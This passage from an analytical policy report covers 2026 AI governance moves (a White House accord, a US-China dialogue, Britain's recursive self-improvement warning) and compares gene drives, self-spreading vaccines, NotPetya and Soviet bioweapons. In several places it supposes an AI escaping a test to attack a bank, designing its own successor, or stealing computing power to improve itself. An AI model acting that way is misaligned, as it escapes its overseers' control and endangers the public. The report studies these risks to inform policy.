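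On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it (*'Robust Internal Control'*, NDTV Profit, 2026).

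The accord could apply to companies' internal use of AI more easily than the leaders' statement, because an auditor inside a company could see how the company uses its unreleased models. But a company that ignored the auditor would face no legal penalty. The accord also places no obligations on the government, which remains free to encourage faster research.

After Trump met President Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The two governments planned to hold their next exchange by November.

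An incident channel between the United States and China serves the third interest, because each side wants to know quickly if the other's system has escaped. If an American AI agent broke out of a test and attacked a Chinese bank, a quick explanation could stop China from treating the attack as an act of war. The channel would not prevent the escape, and neither country has to tell the other that its AI has begun to design its own successor.

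If two governments agreed to limit AI self-improvement, each would have to check what the other ran in its data centres and reveal some of what gives it a lead. Their wish to stay ahead therefore discourages the inspections that could prevent a runaway system, even if both fear one.

### Britain's warning

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, went further than the September statement. He warned, using the term "Recursive Self Improvement", that AI was advancing towards systems that could build themselves without human control. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails he wants other countries to accept: people should be able to tell when AI goes wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks, independent experts should check developers' work, and AI should be kept from people who would misuse it.

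Burnham acted on advice that the AI Security Institute (2026), a government body that tests frontier models, had sent him the day before. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the institute's view that present safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. The institute thought AI's abilities could outgrow people's ability to control them, but was not certain.

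Read strictly, the first guardrail forbids full recursive self-improvement, because Burnham told Parliament that he wanted human control "at every level" of AI development. It would permit what companies do now but, like Khanna's proposed ban, doesn't make clear whether anything in between is allowed.

The timetable is slow. Burnham hopes the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, will sign a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027. In Benjamin Todd's extrapolation, described earlier, Claude comes close to fully automating Anthropic's research at about the same time.

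Burnham also said that "elected governments serving the public" must shape AI's future, so he was defending the power of governments as well as public safety. Britain's best-known laboratory, Google DeepMind, has an American owner, so Britain has less to lose from a slower race than the United States does. But he backed his warning by offering other countries the institute's expertise and creating a cabinet committee on AI.

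The Associated Press reports that the institute's American equivalent gets about $10 million a year, an eighth of the British budget. Even with nothing spent on staff, that would pay for daily runs of the research test PaperBench on fewer than three models at the prices given earlier. American officials may know much more through the intelligence agencies, but the public budget suggests that independent testing is a low priority.

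### What the public record cannot settle

Bloomberg's report on the targeting guidance shows how little outsiders can learn from published policy. The guidance is not classified, but the newest public edition dates from 2018. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a passage on completely autonomous systems, and anyone relying on the public edition the next month would have missed it.

Published papers reveal even less about secret projects. A government could condemn weapons that evolve while secretly paying a laboratory to build one. It could also have secretly cancelled such a project because the weapon was uncontrollable. The absence of any confirmed self-modifying weapon in these documents is therefore weak evidence either way.

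The documents also do not show what officials tell companies in private. A government that wanted a lead might ask a company to delay a public release but keep using the model in-house, and the public would see only the delay. Officials might also have urged a company to slow its research. Contracts would be better evidence than speeches, particularly contracts that pay for a system to keep learning after delivery or forbid it from doing so.

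A defence ministry that buys a finished model may know little about how the company made it. An army could insist on frozen weights and test the model for months without anyone in government having examined the process that produced it.

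## Other self-spreading technologies and whether incentives held them back

Governments, scientists and armies have already had to decide whether to release living organisms and computer programs that spread or change without further human choice. These most closely resemble AI in the ecosystem scenario, where copies survive or vanish without anyone choosing which. They are less like a self-modifying product that stays on its maker's computers.

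| | Who gains | Who else could suffer | Can anyone undo a release? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene drives in mosquitoes | People at risk of malaria | Neighbouring countries, if ecosystems change | Only with a second gene drive | No release |
| Self-spreading rabbit vaccine | Hunters and conservationists in Spain | Farmers elsewhere, if it protects rabbits that are pests | Not reliably | One small island trial |
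| Myxoma virus in rabbits | Australian farmers | European wildlife that eats rabbits | No | Deliberate release in the 1950s |
| NotPetya, a computer worm | Russia, in its conflict with Ukraine | Companies around the world | No | Release in 2017 |
| Soviet biological weapons | The Soviet military, in theory | Everyone, including Soviet citizens | Not if the disease is contagious | Secret development |

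### Gene drives

An organism normally passes a particular copy of a gene to about half of its offspring. A gene drive raises this to nearly all of them, so a genetic change can spread through a wild population even if it does the carriers no good. Write q for the share of gene copies that carry the drive. If mating is random, inheritance is perfect and the drive does not affect survival, the share in the next generation is

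1 − (1 − q)²

A gene drive that starts at 1 per cent passes 99 per cent in nine generations, while an ordinary gene would stay at about 1 per cent.

The obvious use of gene drives is against malaria, which killed 610,000 people in 2024, according to World Health Organization (WHO) figures in UA.News' *African countries seek to decide the fate of gene drive themselves*. If a drive prevented even a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 61,000 more deaths. News Ghana's *Gene-Modified Males Could Collapse Malaria Mosquito Populations* describes results from December 2025 in which a drive made most offspring male and wiped out caged populations of *Anopheles gambiae*, one of Africa's main malaria carriers.

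Yet nobody has released a gene-drive mosquito, UA.News reports. Target Malaria, the non-profit research group behind the cage experiments, hopes to run a field trial by 2030.

In *Is Gene Drive Research Losing Traction?*, Lanzaro and Kormos (2025), who work on gene drive mosquitoes, explain the delay from a developer's point of view. They complain that officials face a mass of repetitive guidance, don't know who has the authority to decide, and judge a small trial by the risks of releasing mosquitoes across a continent. They also point out that African malaria programmes depend on foreign funding, and nobody has told governments whether it would continue if a gene drive eliminated the disease. Countries currently get no financial reward for adopting the technology, so a health ministry that took the risk could lose part of its budget if the gene drive worked.

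Governments can also withdraw permission quickly. On 11 August 2025, Target Malaria's team in Burkina Faso released genetically modified mosquitoes without a gene drive, after two national agencies, an ethics committee and the local villages had all agreed (Target Malaria, 2025). A week later the authorities suspended the work, and on 22 August the research ministry ended the project, even though it supervised one of the agencies that had approved the release. The government cited biosafety, limited impact and scientific sovereignty. It also sealed the facilities and promised to destroy the remaining samples, according to APAnews' *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project* (2025).

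### Whether a small trial can stay small

Scientists who want gene drives to succeed disagree about how to test them. In *Field Trials Need Genetic Localization, Not Geographic Isolation*, Esvelt (2025) argues that releasing a drive designed to spread indefinitely is deployment, even if the researchers call it a trial. A single pregnant mosquito in a vehicle could carry it off the test site. The only well-demonstrated way to recall it is to release another drive that overwrites the first, which might protect the ecosystem but would not restore public trust. He would start with localised drives, which become much more common near the release site and then fade.

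Lanzaro and Kormos reply in *Response to "Field Trials Need Genetic Localization, Not Geographic Isolation"* (2025) that mosquitoes on some ocean islands are genetically isolated even from those on neighbouring islands. They also argue that a localised gene drive is the wrong product to test because it would need repeated releases and large breeding facilities, whereas a self-spreading drive could reach remote villages cheaply and keep working through a war or a pandemic.

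Esvelt has the better argument about containment. *Considerations for first field trials of low-threshold gene drive* notes that aircraft, ships and high-altitude winds could all carry mosquitoes off an island, and that the WHO accepts in its guidance that nobody can fully rule this out. But Lanzaro and Kormos are right that a trial of a weaker version leaves the important question open. The drive's ability to spread by itself makes it cheap and effective, but also hard to test safely. A company selling an AI agent that adapts by itself would have a similar problem, because it would learn little about the product from a trial with the learning switched off.

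Gene drives remain in cages only partly because of caution. The people who would benefit most are poor, and a drive that spreads by itself offers a manufacturer few repeat sales. Campaigners quoted in News Ghana's *UN Body Considers Risky New Genetic Technologies* (2024) say that most gene-drive patents are for agriculture, so companies may be more interested in crops. An AI company has a much stronger incentive to release a self-modifying agent, because it can charge customers every month for an agent that runs on its servers, however much the agent changes.

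States have so far funded ways to stop gene drives as well as ways to build them. *CRISPR-Cas and Its Wide-Ranging Applications* reports that DARPA, the American military research agency, announced $65 million in 2017 for methods of controlling, countering and reversing gene drives. The programme's manager compared these methods to brakes, which let people drive fast. Research on reversal can therefore make a later release more likely, because it removes one of the best reasons to refuse it.

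### Two viruses and a vaccine for rabbits

Scientists deliberately released myxoma virus, a self-spreading virus that kills European rabbits, because rabbits were destroying Australian farmland. *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* describes early field releases in which the virus barely spread, because researchers had chosen very dry country without the mosquitoes that carry it. They tried again in wetter areas, and from December 1950 the virus spread rapidly across south-eastern Australia. The dry-country trials had been little help in predicting how the virus would behave elsewhere.

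People also released the virus in France, and it became endemic, as *Novel Trivalent Vectored Vaccine for Control of Myxomatosis* reports. Rabbits are native to Europe, however, and hunters want more of them. At least 29 predators there eat rabbits, including the Iberian lynx, according to *The current status and future directions of myxoma virus*. Ordinary vaccines are no use for wild rabbits because someone would have to catch and inject each one.

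Spanish researchers therefore tried to make a vaccine that rabbits would pass on. They collected twenty strains of myxoma virus from the wild, picked a mild one that still spread, and added protection against a second disease, rabbit haemorrhagic disease. *Self-disseminating vaccines for emerging infectious diseases* (Murphy, Redwood and Jarvis, 2015) summarises the results. In the laboratory, more than half of the rabbits living with vaccinated ones caught the original mild strain and became immune. Only about 12 per cent of the next group caught it from them, and those rabbits were not protected. The modified vaccine behaved similarly. If each rabbit met one new companion, 100 injections would immunise about 50 more rabbits, and the vaccine would then reach only about six others.

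The team also tested the vaccine on an island with about 300 wild rabbits, where it spread to more than half of the uninjected animals exposed to it and remained mild. This is reassuring about that vaccine, but it is weaker evidence about self-spreading vaccines in general, because the strain tended to die out naturally and a commercial version would probably need to spread better.

Some self-spreading products stay off the market because they fail, so the lack of wider use does not prove that restraint works. Murphy and colleagues also describe over a decade of Australian research on a virus meant to make mice infertile. The virus worked when researchers injected it, but it did not pass between mice in the laboratory.

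Scientists' own norms have probably also played a part. AAAS's *Is risky research eroding norms over release of self-spreading viruses?* summarises an argument by Filippa Lentzos and colleagues that virologists had long considered modified self-spreading viruses too unpredictable to use outside a laboratory, but that this agreement was weakening. In King's College London's *Greater controls are needed to tackle potential risks from lab-made 'self-spreading' viruses* (2022), Lentzos says it is far from clear that the benefits outweigh the risks. Supporters of the vaccines disagreed, and Streicker, Bull and Nuismer (2022) called for policy based on evidence in *Self-spreading vaccines*. But evidence of how a vaccine spreads in the wild is hard to get without releasing one. *Rabies in a postpandemic world* discusses whether any such vaccine could spread well enough to work and still seem controllable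 enough for regulators and the public to accept.

A government's refusal to allow a release may not prevent it. Esvelt points out that someone smuggled rabbit haemorrhagic disease from Australia into New Zealand, past some of the strictest biological border controls in the world. Anyone who wanted fewer rabbits could introduce the disease without bearing the wider risks. Published model weights create the same difficulty, except that nobody has to carry them across a border.

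### NotPetya and the record of computer worms

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another. NotPetya, a worm that made data on infected computers unusable, struck Ukraine in June 2017 and quickly reached companies in many other countries, including the shipping firm Maersk and the drug maker Merck. In February 2018 the United States, Britain and several of their allies blamed the Russian military. Russia denied responsibility. The best-known estimate of the total damage, from the White House, is over $10 billion.

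The Russian oil company Rosneft also reported an attack that day, so the worm may have harmed the country that released it. Nobody outside the Russian government knows whether its planners misjudged how far the worm would spread or did not care. Either way, the usual deterrents were weak because most victims were foreign and had little hope of making a state pay damages. In the release inequality from the economic models, the assets at risk, W, were close to zero, so almost any expected military gain justified the release.

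Boudry, who argues that people have domesticated AI, finds the history of computer viruses and worms encouraging. He calls them a "natural experiment" in self-propagating software that has run since the 1980s. Some alter their own code to avoid detection, and there are billions of machines to infect. Yet no worm has taken over the internet, because defenders study each new threat and update their protection before it reaches every computer. Boudry expects defenders to contain runaway AI in the same way. He makes an exception for an AI that improves itself so fast that it wins before anyone can respond, but considers this very implausible.

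The record of computer worms is good evidence that self-copying alone does not lead to disaster, but it also reflects what worm writers wanted. Criminals who want ransoms or passwords need the internet to keep working. NotPetya did so much damage partly because its makers wanted to destroy data, and few worms have been built with both that aim and a state's resources.

A more serious difference is that an ordinary worm does not become more capable as it spreads. Even if it disguises itself differently on each computer, it has the same few methods of attack, so defenders who learn to block those methods have largely dealt with it. Müller and colleagues, the trio who warned about evolvable AI, emphasise in their reply to Boudry that AI models are improving at an alarming rate. A defence that works against a program that learns may later stop working.

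One of Boudry's readers reasonably objected that every processor has an owner, and that an AI trying to improve itself by training would have to steal so much computing power that someone would notice. This makes a rapid takeover using stolen computing power less plausible, but it applies less to an agent that improves only its notes or its scaffold, which takes far less computing power. Defenders will have AI too, so the outcome depends on whose systems improve faster, and we can't predict that from the history of worms.

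### A treaty that a state ignored

The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, partly because it had nuclear ones. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing or stockpiling such weapons, but it then secretly expanded its programme in violation of the treaty. The programme included contagious diseases such as smallpox and plague, even though these act slowly and can infect the army that uses them, which makes them poor weapons by ordinary military standards.

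The Soviet programme probably continued for several reasons. Some officials believed that the Americans were cheating too, and the convention had no inspectors who could have shown otherwise. The programme also employed thousands of scientists and officials whose careers depended on it. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and the work continued. Only in 1992 did President Boris Yeltsin admit that the military had caused the outbreak. The outbreak ended because anthrax rarely passes from one person to another, but a leak of smallpox could have spread much further.

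The Soviet Union is not known to have used its contagious weapons in war, so the case is about secret development, which resembles internal use of AI more than release. Fear of the consequences may well have discouraged the Soviet Union from using the weapons, but it did not stop the research or prevent the fatal accident.

### Technologies that people turned down

The research group AI Impacts has looked for cases in which people gave up a technology out of caution. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines a resisted temptation as one where somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but gave it up because of harms that would not directly affect them. Such harms are externalities, which normally lead people to take too much risk.

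AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from three cases. None of them spreads by itself, but they show what can overcome a large incentive:

- **Geoengineering.** Cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight might be worth $1–10 trillion a year and cost only $1–10 billion, but opposition from climate scientists and activists has blocked even small experiments.
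- **Nuclear power.** Italy banned it, and American safety rules raised the cost of building a plant tenfold.
- **Human challenge trials.** Deliberately infecting volunteers could have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month, but ethics boards are reluctant to approve such trials.

In each case social norms reinforced the rules or replaced them. A drug company that infected volunteers without permission would have lost far more than the fine, because doctors and the public would have turned against it. Regulators also had a personal reason to be cautious, since people blame them for approving something that goes wrong but rarely for refusing something that would have worked.

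Norms can change quickly when they depend on a small community. After the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers on the subject increased more than twentyfold in two years. Norms also work badly when the activity they restrict can be done in secret, and AI Impacts gives Soviet biological weapons as its best example.

The study's main weakness, which its author admits, is that it is unclear who could have collected the trillions of dollars that society would have gained. Pfizer, for example, could not have charged the world for every life saved by an earlier vaccine. Any one decision-maker may have given up closer to $10 billion than $1 trillion, and some may have given up almost nothing. AI developers can expect to keep more of the value they create, so the same norms would have to overcome a stronger incentive.

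Limits on use also slowed the development of nuclear power, because engineers who build few plants have little chance to learn how to make them cheaper. AI Impacts is very unsure whether limits on use would slow AI development in the same way. There is good reason to doubt it, because a company that releases nothing can still learn from using its system internally every day, and outsiders would find it hard to tell a data centre that trains a dangerous model from one that updates a search engine.

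### Who could act alone

The releases that did not happen were dangerous, but they also needed the consent of many people. With gene drives, any of those people can stop the project, and most would gain little from agreeing to it. The releases of NotPetya, myxoma virus and the smuggled rabbit disease each went ahead, despite being irreversible, because someone who wanted the result could act without the agreement of those who might suffer.

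An AI company resembles the second group because it expects to profit and, in most places, needs nobody's permission. But unlike a smuggler or a foreign army, it can lose customers and be taken to court. It can also withdraw a product that runs only on its own servers, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o. Being able to withdraw the product makes a first release less dangerous than releasing a mosquito, but it also gives the company less reason to hesitate.

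These cases can suggest such a pattern but cannot show how common it is, because they were chosen for their resemblance to AI or their fame. AI Impacts deliberately looked for refusals, and its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* also lists many candidates it has not investigated, from airships to biological weapons. Failed releases attract little attention, and secret programmes become known only when somebody exposes them. A fairer test would start with every self-spreading technology that had worked in a laboratory by a set date, such as 2000. It would then count how many had since left the laboratory, and record who made each decision and whether they needed anyone's consent.
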